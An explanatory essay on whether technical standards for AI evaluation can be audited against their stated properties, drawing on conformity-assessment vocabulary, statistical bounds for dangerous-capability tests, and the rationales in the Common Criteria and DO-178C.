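# Whether technical standards for AI evaluation can be audited against their stated properties

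## What is a standard for AI evaluation, and what does it mean to audit one?

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance meant for common and repeated use. Standards specify the dimensions of screw threads, the pressure that water pipes must bear and the layout of data files. Standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence, and some cover AI evaluation, which means running an AI system on chosen tasks, or examining it in other ways, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The hardest cases involve general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, including some their developers did not plan for.

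People rely on a standard because they expect that meeting it ensures something, such as a trustworthy test result or a system safe enough to use. Auditing a standard means checking whether that expectation is correct. An assessor can establish that a laboratory or developer has met the standard without learning whether the expectation is correct.

### Who writes standards, and what is in them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two of the main publishers of standards. They define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Carnahan and Phelps, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, 2018). National standards bodies take part in the drafting through technical committees, and a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI. The process is slow and not very open.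 *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives about three years as the usual time from proposal to publication at ISO and IEC, and lists industry's dominance over other participants as a weakness of AI standards. NTIA also found that the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards cited to it in a public consultation cost more than $1,700 in total, which is a real obstacle for an outsider who wants to examine them.

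A standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires its use. European Union law attaches legal effects to certain standards.

Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which is a criterion that can be checked objectively and that a user must meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, which is a course of action the committee considers suitable without ruling out others. "May" marks a permission. A laboratory that doesn't record every prompt can therefore still claim conformance if the standard says it "should" do so, but not if the standard says it "shall". Some documents consist mainly of recommendations. NTIA cites the ISO and IEC guidance on managing AI risk as an example and points out that such guidelines are not a compliance regime.

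The rules also separate normative text, which sets the scope and contains the provisions, from informative text, which gives background or aids understanding. For most purposes "normative" can be read as "binding", although recommendations are also normative and are not binding. Requirements belong in the normative text, but if a committee gives reasons for them, it may put those reasons in an informative introduction or annex.

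ISO/IEC tell standards committees to include only requirements that someone can verify. This excludes subjective phrases like "sufficiently strong", as well as requirements for a product's reliability or lifetime that no known test could confirm in a reasonably short time. Because an assessor cannot verify a requirement that simply says "the system shall be safe", a committee that wants AI systems to be safe has to list requirements an assessor can check and assume that a system that meets them all is safe.

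### Conformance, certification and a coffee pot

Conformance means meeting a standard's requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object of assessment can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim.

Suppose there is a standard for the electrical safety of coffee pots. The manufacturer can test its own pots and declare that they conform, which is a first-party assessment. A hotel chain that plans to buy the pots can check them itself, which is a second-party assessment. A third party is independent of the manufacturer and has no interest in using the pots. If it reviews the evidence and formally states that the pots conform, they are certified. The certifier or testing laboratory can in turn be accredited, which means that another body has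 assessed it and attested to its competence. The organisation that publishes the standard need not take part in any of this. ISO, for example, does not certify anything.

Carnahan and Phelps use the coffee pot to make a point about the standard rather than the people applying it. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. Even if the laboratory measures every cord correctly, the certifier is impartial and the accreditor is thorough, a pot that passes can still give someone a shock. Such a pot is an example of a false pass, a case that meets every requirement of a standard but lacks the property the standard was supposed to secure. For Carnahan and Phelps, the remedy comes before testing, in choosing a standard that specifies all the characteristics essential to the objective.

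### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The same gap can open in AI evaluation, where it is harder to see. Imagine a standard for testing whether a model can break into computer networks. It requires at least a hundred tasks, ten attempts at each, a record of every prompt, and an average score reported with its margin of error. According to its introduction, a conforming evaluation gives a trustworthy estimate of what the model could do for an attacker. Three questions now arise:

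1. Can the model break into networks? This is a question about the AI system.
2. Did the evaluation conform to the standard? An assessor can answer this by counting tasks and reading the records.
3. Does conforming to the standard secure a trustworthy estimate? This is a question about the standard, and it is the one an audit of the standard has to answer.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The imaginary standard contains nothing about tools, so testers could satisfy it without giving the model any means of running code. The model would score badly, but an attacker who connected it to ordinary software might get it to do far more. The evaluation would then conform to the standard while wrongly suggesting that a dangerous model is not dangerous.

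If a conforming evaluation correctly finds a model dangerous, the standard has worked, because it was meant to secure a sound test result, not a harmless model. Other standards tell developers how to manage risk, and people expect those to secure a property of the system or of the organisation that built it. Before looking for false passes, an auditor has to settle whether a standard is about the test result, the system or the organisation. Otherwise the auditor risks faulting a good test method for correctly finding that a model is dangerous.

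The established vocabulary centres on the second question. ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and determining how far it fulfils specified requirements. Validation is the term that sounds closest to asking whether something suits its purpose, but its definition also refers to evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. If the requirements leave out the heating element, neither an audit nor a validation in this sense will assess it. ISO/IEC's guidance for drafters has a similar focus. *Conformity assessment* (2026) covers how to write documents suitable for conformity assessment, with specified requirements for the object and methods for checking them. This makes the second question easier to answer, but requirements that every assessor reads in the same way can still ensure very little.

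The third question has some official recognition. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Lane (2026) distinguishes evaluating a standard from evaluating an AI system. Lane considers broad goals for standards, including innovation and public trust, and finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects either. Whether conforming evaluations give trustworthy results is a narrower question, and in some ways a more tractable one, because answering it does not require tracing a standard's effects through a whole economy.

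### Direct and indirect standards

The third question hardly needs asking for some standards. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) shows why by comparing two software standards.

The first is XML, a format for structured documents that allows one program to read what another has written. The standard specifies the syntax of elements such as tags and attributes. All of this is visible in the file, most of the specification is formal or nearly so, and a file either conforms or does not. The purpose is compatibility, which programs largely achieve by following the same clear syntax. Graydon and Kelly consider such a standard fit for purpose if it clearly separates conforming from non-conforming documents and enough people adopt it.

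The second is DO-178B, a standard for software on board aircraft. It is meant to ensure that the software is suitable for a use where failure can kill people. Because no instrument measures software's contribution to safety, the standard relies on properties of the software and of the process that produced it. Developers must trace the software's requirements through its parts, test it against those requirements, and show that the tests exercise the code to a specified level. For flight-critical software, the tests must show that each condition within a branching decision can change the outcome on its own. Developers must also review or analyse the source code for faults such as using a variable before giving it a value.

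An assessor can check each of these things, but they are not the same as safety. Graydon and Kelly consider DO-178B fit for purpose only if the contributions that conforming software makes to hazards and their management are acceptable. That is a matter of degree and depends on what happens in aircraft, so nobody can settle it by reading the standard for clarity. They therefore think the usual way of reviewing a draft, informal comment from interested parties, suits XML much better than DO-178B, and they propose a more structured method of criticism.

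A standard can be indirect and still be well drafted. ISO/IEC tell committees to specify performance wherever possible and to leave the design open, and Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this preference with a water pipe. A performance standard gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way of testing a sample, while a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which would exclude a steel pipe that works just as well. But committees specify the process when testing the finished product can't establish what they need to know. The ISO/IEC drafting rules accept that such testing is sometimes not enough, and mention pressure vessels as a product whose manufacturing may also have to be inspected.

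AI standards include both kinds. Lane's list of urgent topics includes terminology, methods and metrics for testing, risk management, security, transparency and training data practices. A terminology standard is similar to XML, as is a common file format for reporting test results. Standards for most of the other topics are more like DO-178B. People want them to produce a result they can believe or a system they can safely use. Assessors can't see credibility or safety in the records they inspect, both come in degrees, and committees have to pursue them with requirements written largely in ordinary prose.

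Unlike a process document, an evaluation produces a score, which directly measures how a model responded to a particular set of requests. A requirement that a model refuse 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests resembles the pressure test for the pipe in this respect. But water in the pipe will press on it in much the same way as water in the laboratory did, while the list is only a sample that somebody chose. The model's users will send other requests, and some of those users will be trying to get round the refusals. Applying the score to the model in use requires further reasons for thinking that the list resembles what the model will meet.

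### Stated property, rationale and assurance argument

Those further reasons are what an auditor of standards examines, and three terms help to describe them.

A standard's stated property is what, according to its text, will be true of a system, test result or organisation that meets its requirements. This can be much less than readers assume. NTIA describes standards that provide ways to measure risk without setting the level at which risk becomes unacceptable. It sees advantages in such standards because they age better, but warns that compliance with them does not show that anyone has managed the risks acceptably. Such a standard may deliver everything it states, in which case the mistake lies with the reader who took it as certifying safety. Graydon and Kelly instead assess a standard against the claim its users want conformance to support, whether or not the text contains that claim.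 An auditor can reasonably assess a standard against either its stated property or its users' claim, as long as the report makes clear which.

The rationale is the reasoning, with its assumptions and evidence, that links the requirements to the stated property. It closely resembles an assurance argument in safety engineering, which is a structured set of claims, sub-claims and evidence supporting a conclusion such as "this system is safe enough". A safety argument and its evidence together make up a safety case, which the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to produce. Both are necessary because, as Graydon and Kelly observe, the evidence grounds the conclusion and the argument explains what the evidence is for.

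Their example is a robot that carries parts around a factory. The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe to operate, given a definition of "adequately safe" and a description of the factory floor. The argument then addresses each hazard in a log, including collision with a worker. This hazard is said to be under control because the robot stops short of a person in its path. That claim is supported by test results and assumes that workers will not move faster than 20 miles per hour. With the argument written out, a critic can ask whether the log is missing a hazard, whether the tests used the same kind of floor, or whether anyone in the factory drives a vehicle.

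A standard's rationale needs the same parts, but it is harder to write. The safety case covers one robot in one factory, and its developers can inspect both. The rationale for a standard has to cover every case that meets the requirements, including systems that did not exist when the committee met and evaluations by people who want to conform with as little effort as possible. In the network example, the committee would have to explain why a hundred tasks, ten attempts and a complete record produce a trustworthy estimate no matter who runs the test. That explanation would have to assume that testers give the model the tools an attacker would have. No requirement in the standard ensures this, and an auditor could discover the gap without testing any models.

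## What can such a standard claim to secure, and when can the claim be tested?

The imaginary network-testing standard had a recognisable aim, which was to give a trustworthy estimate of what a model could do for an attacker. An auditor of a real standard may first have to work out the aim and what kind of thing it concerns. Under the draft guidance in ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), a standard's scope should define the object of assessment but may do so implicitly, so readers could pick the wrong object.

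### Systems, results and organisations

A standard for AI evaluation usually claims to secure a property of a system, a test result or an organisation. A system might be unable to break into a network, or might refuse to help someone break into one. A test result is valid if the test measures what people take it to measure, reliable if repeating the test would give much the same answer, and comparable if readers can set it beside another laboratory's result or another model's. An organisation might have competent staff or a working process for handling incidents.

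A standard can secure one property of a result without securing the others. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave two models each question in GAIA, a benchmark that calls for reasoning and tool use, 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. This means that about 30% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between questions, and about 70% from differences between attempts at the same question. A standard that required many attempts per question would make the average score more reliable, but it wouldn't make GAIA a valid measure of any particular ability.

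Comparability can fail even when each score is correct. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each score correctly recorded how a model had done on those problems, but the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking at the 95% level.

Standards for organisations are easy to misread as standards for products. ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, but buyers often use certification to it as a reason to trust what the organisation sells. According to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, customers can expect a certified organisation to consistently provide products that meet customers' and legal requirements. The certificate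 does not mean that the products are superior, that anyone has certified the products themselves, or that every product will conform.

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including leadership commitment and the handling of AI-related risks. A customer who sees the certificate may make the same mistake and take it for a test of the developer's model. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in 2024, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the EU's AI Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company could manage every AI risk to its own objectives and still sell a system that harms people, if their injuries cost the company nothing. The JRC therefore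 wants standards for the Act to cover systems and products as well as organisations.

### Four ways for a standard to work

Identifying the object does not settle what the standard should do for it. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports on a 2014 workshop about standards for safety-critical software and sorts the participants' ideas of what it means for a standard to "work" into four groups.

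One idea is that a standard bounds uncertainty about a claim because each requirement catches some faults, and the requirements together leave so few that a certifier can accept the remaining risk. DO-178C, the successor to the aviation standard DO-178B, has this kind of aim. It offers guidance for determining "with an acceptable level of confidence" that software complies with airworthiness requirements. Graydon and Holloway think this is the most relevant sense in which a standard can work for anyone deciding whether to put a system into service. They also think nobody yet knows enough to say whether any existing standard works in this sense.

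A less ambitious standard reduces the risk of particular mistakes, ideally the frequent or severe ones. It usefully focuses on past failures, but its protection may not carry over to new technology. For example, a ban on most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly-language programs, but it can't apply to programs in most modern languages.

A standard may also work by promoting competence. Developers may learn good practice by reading it and looking up the methods it mentions, or the effort of complying may keep incompetent firms out of the market. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

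Finally, a standard can give certifiers leverage. A certifier who can withhold a certificate can press a developer to adopt a safer design, even where the requirements are ambiguous or incomplete. This only helps if the certifier can recognise an unsafe system without relying on the standard.

These meanings lead to different verdicts on the same standard. The model in the network test scored badly because the testers gave it no tools. That misleading result is direct evidence against the standard as a bound on uncertainty, but much weaker evidence against it as a way of teaching laboratories to keep proper records. A certifier with leverage might have asked about the tools before signing anything. Unless the text fixes one meaning in advance, people who defend a standard can switch meanings after a failure.

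Graydon and Holloway complain that statements of a standard's aims are rarely testable hypotheses about its effects on safety or correctness. Some are vague, some conflict with the body of the standard, and others avoid important issues. Their example is ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which offers "guidance to help avoid" the risks from failures of electrical and electronic components. Almost any reduction in risk would satisfy this wording, and it does not commit the standard to a level of remaining risk that is acceptable under any well-known theory. They concede that it may be unfair to expect more of a consensus document for a varied supply chain, but they still want committees to define what it means for their standards to work. Where that meaning varies with the use, they suggest that regulators could define it.

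A standard's aim can also be precise but concern the wrong thing. Software is correct if it behaves as specified, but it is safe only if the specified behaviour is safe in the surrounding system. DO-178C mainly addresses correctness. It assumes that the software's requirements already come from a safety analysis of the whole system, which is outside its scope. ISO 26262 includes hazard assessment, but only for failures of individual electrical and electronic items. It covers the design of an electronic stability control system but not the decision whether to fit one, which might matter more. In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a car radio that adjusts its volume to the car's speed may work exactly as specified, but the data link it needs to the engine controls might give an attacker a route to the brakes.

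An AI standard could have the same limitation. It could ensure correctness, meaning that a model refuses every request its developer's policy prohibits, without ensuring that the policy prohibits the right requests.

### What a testable claim needs

An auditor can find a claim false only if it specifies an object, conditions of use, a threshold, a confidence level and a time limit.

The object of the claim has to be more than the name of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a rate of harmful answers also depends on how testers try to elicit harm, how they score the answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. The unit of counting matters too. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates that this is consistent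 with a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Nobody can work out the rate per response from the published figures, so they can't be used to test a claim about that rate.

Conditions of use can change what a clean record means. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published dangerous-capability test with four stages. Two Google models each started ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage and failed every time. Suppose an agent keeps trying, and someone wants to claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for up to 185 attempts at a stage if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures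 assume that the agent in use does no better at any stage than it did from the prepared states, which the test doesn't check.

The IAF and ISO statement describes conformity as consistent and allows that some products may fail, but it doesn't specify what share of failures would count as inconsistent. Adding such a threshold makes a claim refutable in principle, though the evidence may be impractical to collect. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 independent trials without a harmful answer to keep the chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate of harm below 5%. For a rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

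The confidence level limits how often the procedure may err. With 95% confidence, a model at or above the threshold should pass at most 5% of the time. This is easily confused with a 95% chance that a passing model is below the threshold, but that chance also depends on how many of the models tested are at or above it.

A time limit is necessary because developers update their models and attackers acquire better tools. Without one, nobody could tell whether a dangerous success two years after the test refuted the claim or only showed that the certificate was too old.

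### An invented standard and its arithmetic

The following invented standard covers a class of dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in web servers. It states with 95% confidence that a passing model, using a listed set of tools, succeeds at tasks in the class less than 1% of the time. The claim covers six months, as long as neither the model nor the tools change. The laboratory draws 20 tasks at random from the class and gives the model 15 attempts at each. The model passes if it never succeeds.

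That makes 300 attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. Solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300 the bound is 0.99%, or about 1.0%, and the standard seems to secure exactly what it states. The rule of three is a shortcut that gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit when no event occurs in n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) trace it to the exact limit in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. The bound depends on the random draw of tasks. Kaur shows that when the tasks in the test and the tasks in use come from different populations, a test with no events does not by itself put an upper limit on the rate in use.

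Repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent, because a model may be able to exploit one flaw but not the next. In the extreme case, all 15 attempts at a task have the same outcome, so the last 14 add no information. The laboratory then has 20 observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, gives the same bound for a check with no false alarms across 20 components. It concludes only that the rate was below a prespecified limit of 20%. Twenty clean observations can support that claim, but not a claim that the rate is below 1%.

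Now consider a model that always solves 5% of the tasks in the class and never solves the others. Its success rate is five times the limit. It passes whenever none of the 20 tasks is one that it can solve, and the probability of that is

0.95^20 = 0.358

or about 36%. According to the standard's confidence level, a model this bad should pass at most 5% of the time. If its successes had been scattered independently over the attempts, it would have passed about once in five million tests (0.95^300).

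Real models fall between these extremes. Zhou and colleagues ran every problem five times, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The intraclass correlations had a median of 0.744. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA. Statisticians use such a correlation, written ρ, to calculate how much information repeated attempts carry. With m attempts at each task, they divide the total number of attempts by the design effect:

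1 + (m − 1)ρ

At ρ = 0.744, the 300 attempts are worth about 26 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting a figure like this into the formula for the exact bound, which needs a whole number of independent trials. One alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which every task has its own probability of success and ρ determines how widely these probabilities vary. For the invented standard, it gives these bounds:

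| Correlation between attempts at the same task | 95% upper bound after 300 failures |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent attempts) | 1.0% |
| 0.304 (lowest in Mustahsan and colleagues) | 2.9% |
| 0.744 (median in Zhou and colleagues) | 7.4% |
| 1 (identical outcomes) | 13.9% |

The middle rows are rough guides because the correlations come from programming problems and general questions, and may differ for dangerous tasks that a model almost never solves. But even with the lowest correlation, the bound is nearly three times the figure stated in the standard.

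Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the stated property. If the standard concerned only the 20 tasks themselves, repeated attempts would be the right evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual interval, which pools all attempts, was about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems and about twice the correct width for conclusions about the same problems. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), with 15 tasks and five repetitions of each, treats the task as the unit of analysis because intervals over attempts would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower.

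The committee could repair its standard without adding a single attempt, by requiring 299 tasks with one attempt at each. Mustahsan and colleagues give the general reason. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task. If the total number of attempts, nT, stays the same, the second term stays the same too, and only more tasks will reduce the first. Writing 299 dangerous tasks would be expensive, however, and variations on a few templates would bring the clustering back. A committee that can't afford them could keep the 20 tasks and raise its stated limit from 1% to 14%.

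A joint claim about several classes of task requires more test tasks in each class. Suppose the invented standard covers 20 classes and the committee wants 95% confidence in all 20 claims together. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving AI graders, handles a joint claim over 20 statements by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. The same method would raise the standard's requirement from 299 tasks to 597 in every class.

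### False passes and base rates

A bad model's 36% chance of passing does not mean that 36% of passing models are bad. That share depends on the base rate, the proportion of bad models among those that take the test. Let b be the base rate, f the chance that a bad model passes, and g the chance that a good one does. Then

share of bad models among those that pass = bf / (bf + (1 − b)g)

Suppose that 10% of models are bad in the way just described and that every good model passes. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are bad, and about 36 of these pass along with all 900 good ones, so about 3.8% of passes are false. If half of all models were bad, the share would be 26%, and if only 1% were bad, it would be below 0.4%. Kaur expresses the same relation in odds, multiplying the odds that a model is bad before the test by f/g to get the odds after a pass. In the 10% case, the odds fall from 1:9 to about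 1:25.

Assuming that every good model passes slightly understates the share of false passes. A model that always solves 0.5% of the tasks is within the limit but passes only 90% of the time. If all the good models were like that, the share would rise to 4.2%.

The 3.8% is low mostly because few of the submitted models were bad, so a committee that quoted it as evidence that its standard works would be overstating the standard's effect. With no requirements, 10% of certified models would have been bad. If only 5% of bad models had passed, as the standard's confidence level implies, the share would have been under 0.6%. To judge the standard separately from the applicants, an auditor needs to know f. A laboratory can estimate f by running the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models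 but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

An auditor can find the flaw in the invented standard before anyone runs a model, if the committee has written down both the stated property and the assumption behind it. The property is a success rate below 1% across a class of tasks, with 95% confidence, and the assumption is that all 300 attempts are independent. The auditor can compare these with the requirement of 20 tasks and see that they are inconsistent. If the committee had written only that the standard helps to avoid the release of dangerous models, a 36% chance of passing a bad one would not have contradicted the text.

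## Should a standard publish the reasoning behind its requirements?

Real committees rarely state their aims and assumptions as plainly as the invented one did. Some software safety engineers think committees should, and there are precedents in computer security and aviation.

### Four designs

The committee could have published the invented standard in any of four forms. The shortest contains only requirements: draw 20 tasks at random, give the model 15 attempts at each, and pass it if it never succeeds. An assessor can check all of this, but nobody can show that the standard fails to achieve a stated result, because the text doesn't specify any particular success rate.

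The committee could instead state only the property, a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and let each laboratory choose its own test. One laboratory might give the model 299 tasks once each, and another might give it 20 tasks 15 times each. The assessor would have to work out that only the first test supports the claim.

A third version keeps the requirements and adds explanatory notes. A note might say that laboratories have to repeat each task because models don't always respond in the same way. This is true and might dissuade a laboratory from skipping the repeats, but it doesn't show that 20 tasks are enough. Explanatory notes can fill a whole document, as in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the tenth part of ISO 26262. *Rationales for Standards*, a short essay by a reader of industrial security standards, points to the programming languages Ada and C, whose working groups have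 published their broader goals, the options they rejected and the less obvious problems with other approaches.

The fourth version has requirements, a stated property and a full argument that meeting the requirements ensures the property. The committee would argue that 300 independent failures put the upper bound at 0.99%, and would state its assumption that attempts at the same task are independent. The argument is wrong, but a reader can see where. Some engineers call this design a rationalized standard. It combines a goal, guidance that should achieve the goal if people follow it correctly, and the reasons for confidence that it will.

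Definitions from *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) help to separate the four designs. An argument, as defined there, needs a conclusion, at least one premise, and an explanation of why the audience should accept the conclusion because of the premise. A bare property is only a conclusion, and bare requirements can at most supply premises. Notes may include some of the reasoning, but only the fourth design has to include all of it.

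### The case for a full argument

The case for publishing the reasoning begins with why people want conformance. Someone who buys a certified coffee pot wants one that won't give them an electric shock, and the certificate is useful only as a sign of that. *Safety Standards* (Knight, 2014) therefore proposes structuring standards around the desired properties of the things that conform to them.

Standards do not usually show how their requirements produce their stated properties. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, describes the aviation software standard DO-178C as "mostly rationale-free". According to a report from the research institute SRI, standards in general essentially specify only the evidence that developers must produce, and an assurance case mainly adds an explicit argument.

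If both premises are right, readers lack information they need to judge, adapt or revise a standard. A customer whose circumstances differ from those the committee had in mind can't tell whether the requirements are enough. A developer who wants to replace a required test with a mathematical proof has to know what the test was for. Researchers at the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ had to reconstruct parts of the reasoning behind DO-178B when they studied how to justify such substitutions.

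Holloway's example for revision is DO-178B, which had a good safety record. Holloway wrote before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down. At the time, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, but it was hard to predict whether the standard would continue to succeed without knowing why it had succeeded so far.

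The case for publishing a standard's reasoning has limits. Experts can often reconstruct missing reasons, and people can judge some standards by their results. The case also rests on examples rather than a measured comparison of standards with and without published reasoning. It does show that when the reasoning is unpublished, each reader has to redo the committee's thinking with less information than the committee had.

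Publishing an argument doesn't make it sound, and Knight (2012), in *A Standard for Standards?*, also recommends changes to how standards are reviewed and tested. Knight calls public comment an ad hoc and ineffective form of review, and says the standards organisation should instead pay independent experts to review the work from the beginning and name them in the published standard. Linguists should check that the text is clear, unambiguous and complete. Before final publication, people should try the standard out in a "laboratory" setting, assess how effective and useful it is, and repair it where necessary.

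Knight would also limit a standard's life to five years. DO-178B lasted for about two decades while guidance and supplements accumulated around it, and Knight thinks this made it incomprehensible and ineffective. That view is hard to reconcile with the safety record Holloway cites, unless developers succeeded for reasons that had little to do with the standard's text.

In the last proposal, Knight would make all standards free to read and charge organisations when they claim compliance, either to a regulator or in their advertising. When Knight was writing, DO-178C cost $290 and the second edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, cost $2,743. Free access would let critics examine a published rationale that they couldn't otherwise afford.

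### Rationales in the Common Criteria

The closest thing to the fourth design in regular use is the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (also published as ISO/IEC 15408), a framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Groups of experts write a separate list of requirements, called a protection profile, for each type of product, and laboratories evaluate individual products against it.

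A protection profile begins with a security problem, which consists of threats, the security policies of the organisations that will use the product, and assumptions about the product's environment. It then sets objectives for the product and its environment, and finally lists detailed requirements. A profile for application software, issued under the Common Criteria (2023), has separate sections on the rationale for its objectives and for its security functional requirements, which specify what the product must do.

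Suppose one of the threats is an attacker who listens to network traffic. The corresponding objective might be to keep data confidential in transit, and the requirements might call for encryption with particular protocols. The profile has to trace each objective back to the threats, policies or assumptions it addresses, which exposes any threat that no objective addresses and any objective that serves no purpose.

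The Common Criteria also require a justification for the tracing, since a table can link a threat to an objective that does little about it. The justification must show that achieving the objectives would remove the threat, reduce it enough or sufficiently limit its effects. A list of objectives alone doesn't count. Evaluators examine the profile before laboratories use it to evaluate products. They check whether the objectives linked to each threat are sufficient to counter it and whether each one contributes. They then check in a similar way that the functional requirements meet the objectives for the product.

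Some profiles use what the ISO/IEC draft of the framework's fifth part calls "direct rationale". They leave out the objectives for the product and link its requirements directly to the threats. This shortens the document, but each link then needs more explanation.

A profile's reasoning is weakest for its assurance requirements, which determine how thoroughly the laboratory must examine and test the product. The profile must include an explanation of why these requirements were chosen, but under the methodology for version 3.1, evaluators accept any coherent explanation that does not obviously conflict with the rest of the profile. It doesn't have to show that the chosen amount of testing would catch a product that fails to meet its functional requirements. An auditor of AI evaluation standards would most want this reasoning, because those standards are mostly about how to test. A rationale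 modelled on this part of a profile would leave out the step that failed in the invented standard.

The framework provides for cases where the prescribed checks are inadequate. Under a template for documents that accompany protection profiles, an evaluator who has successfully completed all the evaluation activities can still fail the product, but must specifically justify why the activities were not sufficient for it. This gives evaluators an official way to report a false pass.

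Knight's other proposals also have precedents. In March 2004, the managers of the framework issued revised criteria for profiles as a "Trial Use version" of the Common Criteria (2004). According to the foreword of the Common Criteria (2017), one aim of version 3.1 was to reduce or eliminate activities that contribute little to a product's final assurance. To do that well, the revisers needed some idea of what each activity contributed.

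A standard can give a rationale for every profile without giving one for the framework as a whole. Graydon and Kelly found 121 issues when they reconstructed and criticised an argument for relying on the framework.

### Reconstructing the argument in DO-178C

DO-178C states a property but mostly leaves out the reasoning. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), the committee's terms of reference included documenting the rationale for each objective (something a developer must show) in DO-178B. The committee published only a brief rationale in a companion document, DO-248C, alongside 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers.

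Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, describe a NASA project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that tried to reconstruct the whole argument. They kept as close to the text and speculated as little as possible, and they wrote out the full argument before judging it. FAA staff reviewed drafts, and nobody at the public presentations strongly doubted that the reconstruction was faithful.

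DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect that its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives. At Level D, the lowest level with any, the reconstructed argument concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It has two main premises:

1. The software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements that the aircraft system places on the software.
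2. The finished code satisfies those high-level requirements.

These premises are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety. Getting from one to the other depends on a separate safety analysis, which DO-178C assumes so inconspicuously that some of its critics seem unaware of it, according to Holloway and Graydon.

The reasoning behind the first premise was harder to reconstruct. A developer must show that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent, compliant with the system requirements, and traceable to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion of why showing this is enough. They could only write that it "is sufficient for Level D software", which restates the step without justifying it. They had to do this repeatedly.

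The differences between levels are also puzzling. Level C adds, among other things, that the high-level requirements must be verifiable, and Level B adds that they must be compatible with the computer that will run the software. If Level D software is acceptable without these checks, someone could ask why Level C software is not. More dangerous software calls for more confidence, but this doesn't explain why the committee added these particular checks at these levels. Holloway and Graydon think the adequacy of the supporting arguments depends on details of individual projects, and see this as a reason for the FAA to continue approving software only as part of specific products.

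Even with these gaps, the reconstruction produced practical warnings. Holloway and Graydon conclude that, because DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, it would not be enough on its own for an industry where software developers usually write their own requirements. They also found that the argument depends on the developer's records being complete, although no objective directly requires anyone to show that the software's requirements are complete.

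Holloway also made a preliminary classification of the 71 objectives for Level A, assigning 21 to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 to an argument for confidence in that conclusion, and 14 to background. Software is incorrect if it does not comply with its requirements, but it may still be correct when its tests never ran some of its statements, although there is less reason to believe so. Developers who want to drop an objective need to know which group it belongs to.

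### Stating properties and leaving the means open

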